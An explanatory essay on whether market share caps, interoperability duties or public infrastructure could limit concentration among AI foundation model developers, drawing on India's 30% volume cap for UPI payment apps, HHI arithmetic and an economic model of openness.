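# Market share caps and public rails as tools against concentration in AI models

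## Payment apps, AI models and three ways to limit a leading firm

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms supply most of a market. In 2020 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by Indian banks, tried to limit concentration among payment apps. It ruled that no app may start more than 30% of the transactions on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's shared network for instant payments between bank accounts. NPCI has yet to enforce this volume cap on the apps that exceed it.

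A similar worry has since arisen about foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones. A government that wanted to keep any one company from dominating could cap each company's market share, as India did on paper. It could instead require the leading firms to interoperate with their rivals, or pay for infrastructure that every competitor may use. UPI combines all three approaches in one market.

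### How a UPI payment works

India's central bank and the Indian Banks' Association set up the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) under a 2007 law to run retail payment systems, according to NPCI's *Guide to On-boarding and Off-boarding*. NPCI launched a pilot of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) with 21 banks on 11 April 2016. By September 2025, UPI was processing more than 19 billion transactions a month, according to *India's Frictionless Payments* (Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria, 2025).

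To use it, a person installs a payment app, which ties her phone number to that particular handset by sending an automatic encrypted text message. She picks a payment address in the form name@handle, links a bank account to it and sets a PIN. Shandilya (2021), in *UPI 102*, follows what happens when Alice, who uses the app PhonePe and banks with HDFC, sends 1,000 rupees to Bob, who uses Google Pay and banks with the State Bank of India:

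1. Alice types Bob's address, bob@axis, and the amount into PhonePe. She enters her PIN in a small piece of NPCI software that sits inside the app and encrypts the PIN, so that PhonePe cannot read it.
2. PhonePe checks that the request comes from the handset she registered. It passes the request to its partner bank, ICICI, which sends it on to NPCI.
3. NPCI looks up the handle "axis", finds that Axis Bank manages it, and asks Axis which account stands behind Bob's address. Axis replies with his account at the State Bank.
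4. NPCI asks HDFC to take the money. HDFC verifies the PIN, the balance and Alice's daily limit, then debits her account.
5. NPCI tells the State Bank to credit Bob, and it does.
6. NPCI confirms the payment to both apps through their partner banks, and each app notifies its user.

The banks have not yet paid one another. NPCI later adds up what each bank owes and is owed, and moves only the difference between the banks' accounts at the central bank. NPCI's *Settlement Process* sets out this procedure. Alice dealt with only one of the seven organisations involved in her payment.

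All apps share the middle of this chain. NPCI owns the central system, allots the handles, supplies the PIN software and writes the rules, and no app can route a UPI payment around it. Apps compete for payers on design, reliability and promotions. A non-bank app never holds the customer's money. NPCI requires it to join the network through a partner bank, which must let customers link an account at any bank on UPI. Alice can therefore leave PhonePe and keep her HDFC account. She may need a new payment address, because under NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines* the provider issues the address with its own handle.

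The volume cap applies to the payer's app. NPCI can calculate each app's share from its own records because every payment crosses its system. Open entry did not spread payments widely among apps. Copestake and colleagues report that more than 200 apps joined, but three of them start over 95% of payments.

### The layers of AI supply

AI has no single market for a cap to apply to. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into at least five layers, each supplying those above it. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, use much the same scheme. The right-hand column below gives a possible target for a limit at each layer.

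| Layer | What it supplies | Examples | What a limit could act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, AMD | A seller's share of sales, or the share of chips one buyer holds |
| Cloud | Data centres and rented computing power | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Share of capacity; fees for moving to a rival |
| Data | Text, images, audio and video for training | Public web pages; the user data of Google or Meta | Exclusive deals; access to datasets |
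| Foundation models | General models that others adapt | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Share of use or revenue; common technical interfaces |
| Applications | Products that people use directly | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot | Share of users; the right to take one's history elsewhere |

The application layer is the closest match to PhonePe, because it is the part customers see and choose. A model developer such as OpenAI produces the answer its customer pays for, whereas PhonePe passes on an instruction that banks and NPCI execute. Sending 1,000 rupees to Bob has the same result on any payment app, but two models may give different answers to the same question.

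AI also has no counterpart to NPCI's central system. A question to ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, and no neutral body in between counts it. The OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* says that data on market shares is difficult to obtain. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, gives a partial view. But *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that it leaves out big companies with negotiated contracts and the model developers' own consumer products. A regulator would have to create a way to measure market shares before it could enforce a 30% rule on AI.

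The firms a limit would affect also depend on the layer it applies to. Frost and colleagues found that the listed American AI giants each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. Alphabet designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains models and runs applications. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell little computing power or cloud service to others. A cap on shares of model use could severely constrain OpenAI while leaving Alphabet's position in chips and cloud unchanged.

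### What each tool does

A market share cap limits a firm's size but doesn't address the reasons it grew. If those reasons persist, the regulator has to keep holding the leader back.

Interoperability lets users of one provider deal with users of another, or switch providers without losing data or work. A duty to interoperate makes it easier for customers to leave a firm, but still lets the firm grow as large as they wish. In payments, it means Alice can pay Bob whichever app he uses. In AI, it might mean a business can point its software at a different model without rewriting it, or a person can move her chat history to a new assistant.

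Public infrastructure lowers the cost of entry by supplying what rivals would otherwise have to build or buy. A newcomer to Indian payments does not need to sign up 150 banks one at a time, because UPI has already connected them. For a small AI developer, the equivalent might be a public dataset or computing time in a publicly funded data centre.

Digital public infrastructure is a more exact term. In 2023, under India's presidency, the G20 agreed to describe it as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable", which can be built on open standards and which operates under legal frameworks meant to promote inclusion and competition, among other things. The World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* stresses reuse of basic functions by many public and private services. Nagar and Eaves (2024), in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and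 Digital Public Infrastructure*, list the usual types with an example of each: digital identity (India's Aadhaar), payments (Brazil's Pix) and data exchange (Estonia's X-Road).

Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma (2025), in *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure*, compare the arrangement to a railway. The government lays the track, signalling systems go on top of it, and public and private operators run the trains. The shared layer, or "public rails", is separate from the apps that run on it. The paper places India midway between countries where private platforms own the whole system and countries where the state provides everything, including the final service. It also distinguishes such infrastructure from digital public goods, which include open-source software, open data and open AI models. By that definition, an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others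 to run and adapt, could qualify as a digital public good. It would still need computing power and a service around it to count as infrastructure.

### Measuring a leading firm's position

**Market share** is one firm's portion of a market's total, and it depends heavily on what one counts. *The organisation of digital payments in India* (Cornelli, Frost and colleagues, 2024) reports that UPI carried 81.8% of India's digital payments by number in March 2024, but only 8.7% by value. The share by value is much lower because people use UPI for small purchases.

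The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI)** condenses all the shares in a market into one number. It is the sum of their squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is a firm's share in per cent. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. The example in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* is a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. In reviewing mergers, the U.S. Department of Justice treats anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

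The same arithmetic shows that a 30% cap is modest. A market under such a cap must have at least four firms, and the most concentrated split allowed is 30, 30, 30 and 10, for an HHI of 2,800. India could fully enforce its rule and still have a market that American officials would call highly concentrated. But the cap would rule out a split of 50, 40 and 10, which has an HHI of 4,200.

A product has a **network effect** when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Until 2017, customers of one leading Indian payment firm could pay only one another. Copestake and colleagues found that after the firm joined UPI that year, use of both networks rose. Interoperability changes who benefits from a network effect. When PhonePe signs up Bob, Alice can pay him through any UPI app, so the whole of UPI becomes more useful to her, but PhonePe gains no special hold over her.

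**Contestability** is how easily a new or smaller firm could take customers from the leader, regardless of the leader's current share. The economist William Baumol, the theory's main proponent in 1982, argued that even a market with very few firms can behave competitively if outsiders can enter quickly and leave without loss. No market is perfectly contestable, and training a foundation model requires a large investment that a failed entrant cannot recover. Still, leads can shrink fast. OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026).

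Customers may also **use several providers at once**, which economists call multihoming. Someone with both PhonePe and Google Pay on her phone can choose between them each time she pays. Companies do something similar with AI. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, and that businesses tend to add a model developer to those they already use. There can therefore be considerable competition for new work even when few customers switch. A cap based only on market share would treat a leader whose customers all had alternatives readily available the same as one whose customers had none.

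### Three harms that people attribute to concentration

The standard objection to a dominant firm is that it can charge high prices. Cornelli and colleagues note that a firm in a closed payment system can extract money through high fees or exclusive control of personal data. UPI users pay nothing per transaction and regulation restricts what apps may do with the data, so this is currently a weak reason for capping Indian payment apps. The objection does not clearly apply to AI either. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, although customers' bills can still rise because AI agents use far more of the product for each task. Low prices while firms compete for customers are also poor evidence of what the winner would charge.

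Dependence is a separate problem, and it can arise even when the service is free. If half a country pays through one app, a fault in that app stops half its shops' digital sales until customers find another way to pay. Cornelli and colleagues write that the volume handled by the dominant apps raises concerns about financial stability as well as competition. A cap reduces the number of people one such failure can affect. It does not protect against a fault in NPCI's central system, on which every app relies. Public rails in general make entry easier but create a common point of failure. In AI, several applications that appear independent may run on one model, or several models on one cloud. Gambacorta and Shreeti add that, even without a breakdown, financial firms that rely on the same models and data may all react the same way in a crisis and make it worse.

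Private power is harder to measure. Frost and colleagues argue that the largest AI firms can now set the direction of research and the terms on which others get critical inputs, and the OECD warns that dominant firms could unduly influence regulation. Market share is a poor measure of this power, because a company with 20% of model use that also rents computing power to its competitors may have more leverage over them than one with 40% and no data centres.

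## The case for capping market share

Supporters of a cap want to limit a leading firm before it does harm, rather than go to court afterward. The one-page circular that introduced the volume cap, NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020), contains no accusation against any company. NPCI noted UPI's growth, said it had analysed the risks, and barred any non-bank payment app from starting more than 30% of UPI transactions, measured over the preceding three months. The rule took effect on 1 January 2021, and apps already above 30% got two years from that date to comply.

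NPCI announced the cap to the public the same day in *UPI balances consumer experience with growth outlook with a 30% volume cap* (2020). UPI had just reached two billion transactions a month, and NPCI said its aim was to "protect the UPI ecosystem as it further scales up". It did not name the risks. The fuller reasoning comes from its later documents, interviews with its chief executive, Dilip Asbe, and the smaller apps that stand to gain.

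### Acting without proof of abuse

Competition law in most countries lets a firm grow to any size through its own efforts, and penalises only the abuse of a dominant position. To win a case, an authority has to define the market and show that the firm dominates it and that specific conduct broke the law, which can take years. Under the volume cap, NPCI only has to calculate each app's share of payments. If PhonePe starts 31% of payments, the limit applies whether it got there by obstructing rivals or by making a better app.

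An opinion article in Hindustan Times describes the idea as "not punitive, but preventive", and warns that delay can let concentration become entrenched. Saurabh Thukral and Saloni Sachdeva, who work at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, make the argument at greater length in a personal essay, *Protecting UPI, a jewel among Indian fintech innovations*. They argue that the first technology firms to grow gain advantages that later entrants struggle to overcome, so regulators should worry about concentration early. They cite app stores as a warning, because the stores' owners allegedly used their dominance to charge developers high commissions on payments. They add that India built UPI partly to escape concentration in card payments and could now repeat it.

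When NPCI published its detailed procedure for the cap in March 2021, Google Pay and PhonePe each already had more than 40% of transactions, according to The News Minute's *NPCI issues guidelines for capping market share of UPI apps at 30%*. India therefore did not really set limits "from the start", as Rai claims in *As world grapples with tech monopolies, can India's hard cap be a solution?* A cap is easiest to impose before any firm exceeds it, because no firm has to give up anything. India had to shrink two companies that hundreds of millions of people would come to rely on.

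A long grace period can also encourage the growth that the cap is supposed to prevent. In a note to the finance ministry and the central bank, the India Fintech Foundation, an industry body that hopes to become the sector's self-regulator, called the leaders' expansion "a strategic move" to become too big to fail before NPCI could enforce the rule, according to Outlook Business' *India Fintech Foundation Asks Govt, RBI To Address Concentration Risk On UPI*. The leading app's share of transactions rose slightly during the first grace period, from 44% in April 2021 to 45% in February 2022, according to the NITI Aayog essay. That is consistent with the accusation, but a firm with a popular app would have grown anyway.

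### Limiting dependence on one app

Paytm, a smaller rival of the two leaders, welcomed the rule in 2021, saying it would keep UPI payments from becoming "dependent on any player". According to Inc42, the fear is that outages at a few big apps could stop the whole system. NPCI had already made large apps work through several partner banks to reduce the risk to the banks, and the cap applies similar reasoning to the apps.

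A 30% cap on each app's share of UPI transactions would limit the disruption when one app fails. In October 2026 PhonePe started 45.1% of UPI transactions and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share cap* (2026). If PhonePe failed completely, about 45 of every 100 payments would stop until customers opened another app, and the remaining apps would have to handle 82% more traffic than usual to replace them all. Under a 30% cap, one app's failure would stop at most 30 payments in 100, and the others would have to handle at most 43% more traffic. That would make the system meaningfully more resilient, though an outage at an app with a 30% share would still disrupt payments across the country.

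The market leaders dispute the premise. Rahul Chari, PhonePe's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Business Standard that systemic risk was "a solved engineering problem" and that customers can switch to another app. A cap also would not have helped when UPI faltered for about an hour on 26 March 2025. NPCI's own hardware caused the problem, as Asbe explained in *The UPI of 2016 and today are completely different*, an interview with Kawale.

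Some of the worry about dependence concerns who owns the apps. In *Digital Payment and Online Security Measures for Data Protection* (2024), the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology observed that foreign companies owned both leading apps. It recommended promoting Indian ones, which it thought regulators could supervise more easily than firms that operate in several jurisdictions. A share cap is a poor tool for that purpose because it applies regardless of nationality, and the apps that would pick up PhonePe's lost sign-ups include Amazon Pay and Meta's WhatsApp.

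### Leaving room for newer apps

NPCI has been more open about wanting market share spread across more firms. Its detailed rules, the *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), include the aim "to even out the distribution of market share among all participants". In December 2022, NPCI extended the deadline in its *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) and called on other banks and apps to reach more consumers and bring about "overall market equilibrium". Asbe told Kawale in 2025 that a balanced market share was an objective and that two players were benefiting from network effects.

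Interoperability should have removed the most obvious network effect, but the companies behind smaller apps complain that the dominant apps have subtler advantages. Executives from Amazon Pay, WhatsApp, CRED, MobiKwik and Super.money were due to meet NPCI in April 2026, according to Developments Today's *India's instant-payments boom is running into a competition problem*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting. Their agenda included limits on how the dominant apps sign up users and exploit their contact lists, and fairer access to features such as automatic recurring payments.

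Three months later, several smaller apps, including Paytm, CRED and Super.money, wrote to NPCI to object to a plan to let shoppers save a preferred UPI address with a merchant, Manikandan reported for Reuters. If Alice saves her PhonePe address with an online grocer, she will go straight to her PIN on later purchases without seeing a list of apps, so a rival will have no chance to make her a better offer at checkout. The companies argued that customers who save an address are unlikely ever to change it.

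A cap limits a company's market share, whichever advantage produced it. A regulator that instead wrote separate rules for contact lists, saved addresses and recurring payments would always be responding to the last product design.

Money is the other barrier. UPI apps earn no merchant fee on ordinary payments, so a firm with rich owners can lose money on them for years while a small one cannot. The India Fintech Foundation told the government that the missing fee and the leaders' capital together keep smaller firms out, as Outlook Business reported. A cap would send new users to smaller apps without those apps having to outspend PhonePe on advertising and cashback. The Foundation also proposed a milder measure, a "10 per cent incentive cap" for each app on the subsidy the government pays for small UPI payments, according to Rediff's *UPI Concentration Risk*. More of the subsidy would then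 reach smaller firms, and the leaders could still keep all their customers.

All these companies would profit from the rules they ask for, which is a reason to check their account against someone else's. Asbe gave a different explanation in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026), he said that switching between apps is easy for users and that concentration persists because newer entrants have no viable way to make money. If he is right, a cap would give small apps more users but still no revenue from them. It would help only if the apps could sell those users something else, such as loans or insurance, or if the merchant fee returned.

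### What NPCI counts and how it enforces the limit

NPCI calculates an app's share by number of payments, so a ten-rupee cup of tea counts as much as a month's rent:

app's share = successful payments started on the app ÷ all successful UPI payments

Both figures cover the previous three months, and NPCI recalculates them on a rolling basis, so a festival or a one-week promotion has a limited effect. NPCI counts payments to people and shops, by QR code or on request, as well as recurring payments. An app that works through several partner banks has a different handle at each, and NPCI adds together the payments from all of them.

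A payment counts only towards the payer's app. If a shop using one app sends Alice a request for money and she approves it in PhonePe, the whole transaction counts towards PhonePe's share. An app over the limit may therefore keep signing up merchants, and people who only want to receive money. The rule also covers only non-bank apps. A bank's own app could in principle exceed 30%, although NPCI has said it will extend the cap to other participants in due course.

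Cashback, refunds and payouts to merchants count in the market total but not in an app's own figure, which slightly lowers the measured share of an app that makes many of them. NPCI's own records are also nearly but not entirely complete, because some payments, known as "on-us" transactions, never pass through its central system. App providers must report these by the third day of the following month.

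NPCI warns an app before it reaches the limit:

| Share over three months | NPCI's response | What the app and its partner banks must do |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 27% | First alert | Acknowledge it |
| 27.1% to 30% | Second alert | Show evidence of the steps they have taken |
| Above 30% | Sign-up freeze, unless NPCI grants an exemption | Stop taking new users and give an undertaking to that effect |

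An app that receives an alert might slow its sign-ups or cut back its promotions and cashback. Once it is over the limit, it cannot add new users, but existing users are unaffected. NPCI counts someone as a new user when they ask to link a phone to the app, unless they are an existing customer who has changed phones. It also drafted a message for people an app turns away, with the app's current share, an apology and a promise to tell them when they can join.

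The app can ask for an exemption through its partner bank. NPCI may grant one for up to six months and extend it. During that time the app can accept "moderated" sign-ups, up to 50% of the requests it receives, based on the preceding three months. An app that had been getting two million requests a month could admit about one million. NPCI can also give the app five working days to submit a plan for getting back under the limit.

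If the app is still over the limit when the exemption ends, NPCI can impose penalties under its general UPI rules or block the app's new users from the central system. The second power is unusually strong because NPCI can enforce the limit directly, while most regulators have to order a company to act and then check that it has.

Existing users keep their service during a freeze on new sign-ups, "to the extent possible". A person familiar with the discussions told Business Standard that the rule was "only access channelling", since new customers sign up elsewhere and nobody loses an app they already have. This is the best argument against the charge that the cap punishes consumers. It is also why a freeze might take a long time to work.

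### How fast a freeze would lower a leader's share

NPCI wrote in the NPCI procedure that once sign-ups stop, an app's share "should reduce naturally". Whether it does depends on what existing users do. Start with the simplest case, in which the app's payments stay flat while the market grows at a yearly rate g. If the app begins with a share s, its share after t years is

s / (1 + g)ᵗ

Setting this equal to the cap c and solving for time gives t = ln(s/c) / ln(1 + g). With s at 45.1% and c at 30%, PhonePe would need about 1.8 years if the market grows by 25% a year and 4.3 years if it grows by 10%. Google Pay, at 31.9%, would need a little over three months at 25% growth and just under eight months at 10%.

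Flat volume is a generous assumption, because people who already have PhonePe tend to use it more each year. If the frozen app's own payments grow at a rate h, its share becomes s × ((1 + h) / (1 + g))ᵗ, and the wait lengthens quickly:

| Growth of the frozen app's payments | Growth of the whole market | Years for PhonePe to fall from 45.1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1.8 |
| 0% | 10% | 4.3 |
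| 15% | 25% | 4.9 |
| 20% | 25% | 10.0 |
| 25% | 25% | Never |

In the most important case, shown in the last row, existing users' payments grow as fast as the market, and a complete ban on new customers has no effect on the app's share.

UPI's history suggests which row is realistic. The market grows because more people join and because each person pays more often. A freeze stops the app from adding users, but its existing users can still pay more often. If PhonePe's users increase their payments at the same pace as everyone else, its share falls only as fast as the total number of UPI users rises. The government told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that 264 million users made 46 billion payments in the year to March 2022, and 334 million made 84 billion the following year. Payments rose by 82% but users by only 26%. At that rate of user growth, a freeze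 would have cut an app's share from 45.1% to 30% in about 1.7 years.

User growth now looks much slower. Asbe put the number of users at 400 to 450 million in spring 2025, and PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, put it at 450 million in October 2026. Even from the lower of Asbe's figures, that is growth of about 8% a year, and at that rate the same freeze would last more than five years. These are round numbers from interviews, so the estimate is rough. It could be too long, since some PhonePe users would move to other apps, or too short, since latecomers probably pay less often than established users. But a freeze clearly works best while a market is still gaining users, so the argument for imposing one is stronger early in a market's growth than it is for UPI today.

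### What a 30% ceiling allows

Even full compliance could leave four firms with 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of the market, which gives an HHI of 2,800. PhonePe and Google Pay's current shares alone contribute about 3,050 points (45.1² + 31.9²), so the rule guarantees a reduction of only about 250 points.

The cap could reduce concentration further. If the two leaders fell to 30% each and eight small apps shared the rest equally, the HHI would be 2,000. The cap does not determine which of these outcomes occurs, since it limits the largest firms without directing their lost customers to any particular rival. To guarantee a score below 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration, a regulator would have to set the cap at about 18%.

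Thukral and Sachdeva, who support the cap, raised the same difficulty. They warned in the NITI Aayog essay that a 30% limit could leave the market to a "quadropoly" of four firms, and called for "aggressive thresholds". NPCI may instead raise the limit. Business Standard reports that this remains to be seen, though its source mentioned 40% as a possibility. As few as three firms could satisfy a 40% cap, and the HHI could be as high as 3,600, which is higher than that of a market split 45%, 32% and 23%.

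### Applying the argument to model developers

NPCI and the smaller payment apps argued for a share limit in payments and did not propose one for AI companies. Rai presents India's rule more broadly, as a possible lesson for governments worried about technology giants such as Google and Facebook. Applying the rule to developers of foundation models requires checking whether each of the Indian arguments holds for them too.

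In principle, a cap can still be justified as prevention. A government may fear what a dominant model developer could do in five years but be unable to show that the developer has done anything wrong yet. With a numerical limit, it would not have to prove abuse in a market where products change every few months. But that pace of change also makes it easy to mistake a temporary lead for a lasting one. If a 30% cap on a developer's share of company spending on models had taken effect in 2023, with a two-year grace period like India's, OpenAI would have been under the limit by the deadline without enforcement, because its share fell from 50% to 27%.

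The risk of depending on one provider is a stronger reason to cap model developers than to cap payment apps. The main danger in relying on one payment app is an outage, whereas relying on one model also spreads its mistakes. If half of a country's hospitals used the same model to summarise patient records, a recurring error in its summaries could affect all of those hospitals while the service appeared to be working normally. Capping the model's share at 30% would limit how far the error spread. To do this, the cap would have to count use of the model through other companies' products, since a hospital may not know whose model its software uses.

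The argument about entrants is also stronger for AI models than for payment apps in one respect. A small payment app that gains a million users earns almost nothing from their payments, which is the problem Asbe identified. Model developers charge many of their customers, so if a cap forced the leader to turn a business away, that business would pay a rival instead. It might, however, have to accept a weaker model for its particular task.

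India's method of enforcement, a freeze on new sign-ups, would work poorly for AI because much of the growth in AI use comes from existing customers. A company that already has a contract can go from a few hundred employees asking questions to thousands of software agents running all day and still count as one existing customer. Under the formula above, the developer's share might never fall. A regulator could restrict existing customers' use instead, but that would take away a service people already relied on, which NPCI designed its rule to avoid. The regulator would also have to rely on the developer to carry out the order, because AI has no equivalent of NPCI's central system, where someone else could block the connection.

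## The case for making providers interoperable

Advocates of interoperability think the main problem is that it is hard to leave a provider. They want governments to remove the obstacles to switching and let users decide how large each provider becomes. A developer with 60% of the market would then keep that share only while its customers preferred its product, and no regulator would have to set a cap or turn customers away.

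Brookings' commentary *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) applies this argument to AI, contending that closed model providers lock in software developers, whose applications come to depend on one company's proprietary features. As evidence, it cites research in which closed models took about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Lock-in is only one possible explanation, since some customers will pay more for a slightly better model. But switching providers does have real costs, because a customer may have adapted its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's products, as Marciniak points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

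These costs matter more when products change quickly. Suppose a rival model would save a business $2,000 a month, but moving to it would cost $60,000 in rewritten software and new tests. The move would take 30 months to pay for itself, and both models would probably be obsolete by then. If common standards cut that cost to $6,000, the move would pay for itself in three months.

### What there is to join

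Connecting payment networks removes an advantage that comes purely from size. Imagine 100 people who use three closed payment apps, with 60 on the first, 30 on the second and 10 on the third. Someone on the largest app can pay 59 others, while someone on the smallest can pay only nine. A newcomer has a good reason to choose the largest app even if it is the worst designed, and each one who does widens the gap. Once the networks connect, everyone can pay the other 99, whichever app they use. The apps then have to compete on something else, although a few apps still dominate UPI, India's interoperable payment system.

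AI has no equivalent network to join. Alice can ask Claude a question without reaching anyone who uses ChatGPT, and she doesn't get a better answer if her neighbour uses Claude too. A popular model may still improve faster because its developer earns more revenue and sees more use, but connecting the model to a rival would not give the rival those benefits.

Customers find it hard to leave an AI provider mostly because of what they have built up around its model, such as software, past conversations, tests and links to other programs. Interoperability in AI therefore mainly means being able to reuse these things with another provider. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could be an exception. If Alice's agent had to negotiate with a shop's agent, and agents from different developers could not communicate, the largest developer would have the same advantage as the largest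 closed payment app.

### Four kinds of AI interoperability

Companies have adopted much of this voluntarily, and the law covers only parts of it.

| What becomes interoperable | Voluntary adoption | Legal duty in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interfaces | Many developers accept requests in OpenAI's format | None specific to models |
| Chat history and memory | Some assistants let users download their chats | EU right to data portability, for personal data |
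| Fine-tuning data and evaluations | Customers often keep their own files | EU cloud-switching rules may cover copies the provider holds |
| Links to tools and other agents | Model Context Protocol; Agent2Agent | EU order opening Android features to rival assistants |

A company's software communicates with a model through an application programming interface (API), which fixes the format of requests and replies. A typical request names the model, includes the conversation so far and sets limits such as the maximum length of the reply. If two developers accept the same format, a customer can in principle switch from one to the other by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name.

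The two models may still behave differently. Instructions that reliably produce a short invoice summary from one model may produce three paragraphs from another, so the customer has to test everything again. Copying the leader's format also leaves the leader in control of it. Brookings notes that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the endpoints, or access points, for GPT-3.5.

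Open-weight models avoid some of this dependence because a customer can keep running a model after its developer withdraws it, but the customer still needs compatible software. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs such models on ordinary computers. Before llama.cpp can run a new type of model, someone has to write code for it and convert the model's files into a format the program can load. In a sample of 7,681 accepted code changes, Lee and colleagues found that the share from individual volunteers fell from roughly 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open-weight models. A shared format can therefore shift users' dependence from one company to another. Lee and colleagues recommend compatibility requirements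 and public funding for this kind of software.

Any provider could export a user's chat history as a file, because a transcript is a list of messages with dates and attachments, but using that history elsewhere is harder. An assistant's memory is usually a set of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. A new provider would have to interpret the old notes, decide which still apply and search a long history without slowing every reply.

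ChatGPT has let users download their conversation transcripts since 2023, but a download is of little use if no rival can import it. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) go further and warn that people cannot take their conversation data to another developer, which overstates the problem for transcripts. They suggest exploring a duty on dominant platforms to provide "AI conversation portability", with complete, machine-readable exports. European data protection law already gives people a right to receive personal data they provided to a company, but regulators generally read that right as excluding what the company inferred about them, which could leave out the most useful parts of a chatbot's memory of them.

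Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. A customer who kept the examples, which are usually pairs of inputs and desired answers, can use them to train another model. The resulting changes to the model's parameters do not transfer, because they are specific to that model and a closed developer keeps them on its own servers. Evaluations, the tests a customer uses to check a model's work, transfer better. A hospital, for example, can test any model on the same set of 500 difficult patient records. But staff also learn how a particular model tends to fail, and exporting the customer's data does not transfer that knowledge.

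A common protocol lets models connect to other software without a separate connector for each pairing. Ten assistants and 100 tools would otherwise need up to 1,000 connectors, but if each assistant and tool supports the protocol, 110 implementations are enough. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. A company that runs a calendar service, for example, sets up an MCP server that lists the service's actions and the information each one needs. The model chooses an action and fills in the details, the assistant sends the request, and the server returns the result. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic later transferred it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardises communication between agents.

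A protocol standardises the connection but does not require anyone to accept it. The calendar company could support MCP and still block every assistant except its own. The European Commission is already investigating similar restrictions by Meta on AI providers that reach users through WhatsApp.

### How a developer might respond

A developer that can no longer keep customers by making it hard to leave may change its prices or publish less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies this response with a mathematical model of three firms over two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, such as the coding company Cursor, which adapts it into a product. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

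The incumbent first sets a fee, w, which can be high or low, and a level of openness, η. Openness covers everything it publishes that makes adaptation easier, from documentation and tools to the model's parameters. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. This costs it

cQ² / (1 + η)

where c sets the general cost of adaptation. If the deployer earns θ for each unit of use, its most profitable effort in the first period is

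Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

A lower fee or more openness therefore leads to a better product and more use.

In the second period, experience lowers the cost of staying. The deployer divides its adaptation cost by a further 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much it learns about the incumbent's AI model from using it. If it moves, it loses that benefit but can reuse what the incumbent published, so it divides its cost by 1 + η₁ instead. With equal fees and openness in the second period, it stays if

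kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Openness thus helps the incumbent win business now and helps the entrant take it later. The incumbent has three main strategies:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, publish everything and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and publish little, so that leaving is unattractive.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns too much about it to want to leave.

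If a government requires full openness, an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer the low fee. It switches to Harvest and raises its price. The deployer gains in the second period because the entrant is easier to adopt, but it may invest less in the first. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the first-period loss exceeds the later gain.

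They then let some of the deployer's experience carry over, which is closer to what advocates of interoperability want. If the deployer switches, this divides its adaptation cost by an extra factor of 1 + k̂Q₁, where k̂ measures the experience that remains useful with the entrant's AI model. The table uses their formulas and illustrative values, with k at 0.26 and k̂ at either zero or 0.05. Welfare is the firms' profits plus the benefit to users, in arbitrary units.

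| Full openness required? | Experience carries over? | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Effort in periods 1 and 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4, then 13.6 | 158.7 |
| Yes | No | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 154.2 |
| No | Yes | 2.5 | 0.32 | 1.7, then 8.0 | 62.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1, then 16.3 | 193.5 |

The openness trap is the fall from 158.7 to 154.2, a loss of about 3%. It is also fragile, because with these values and no carry-over it appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model covers. Xu and colleagues find that it disappears once k̂ exceeds roughly 0.005.

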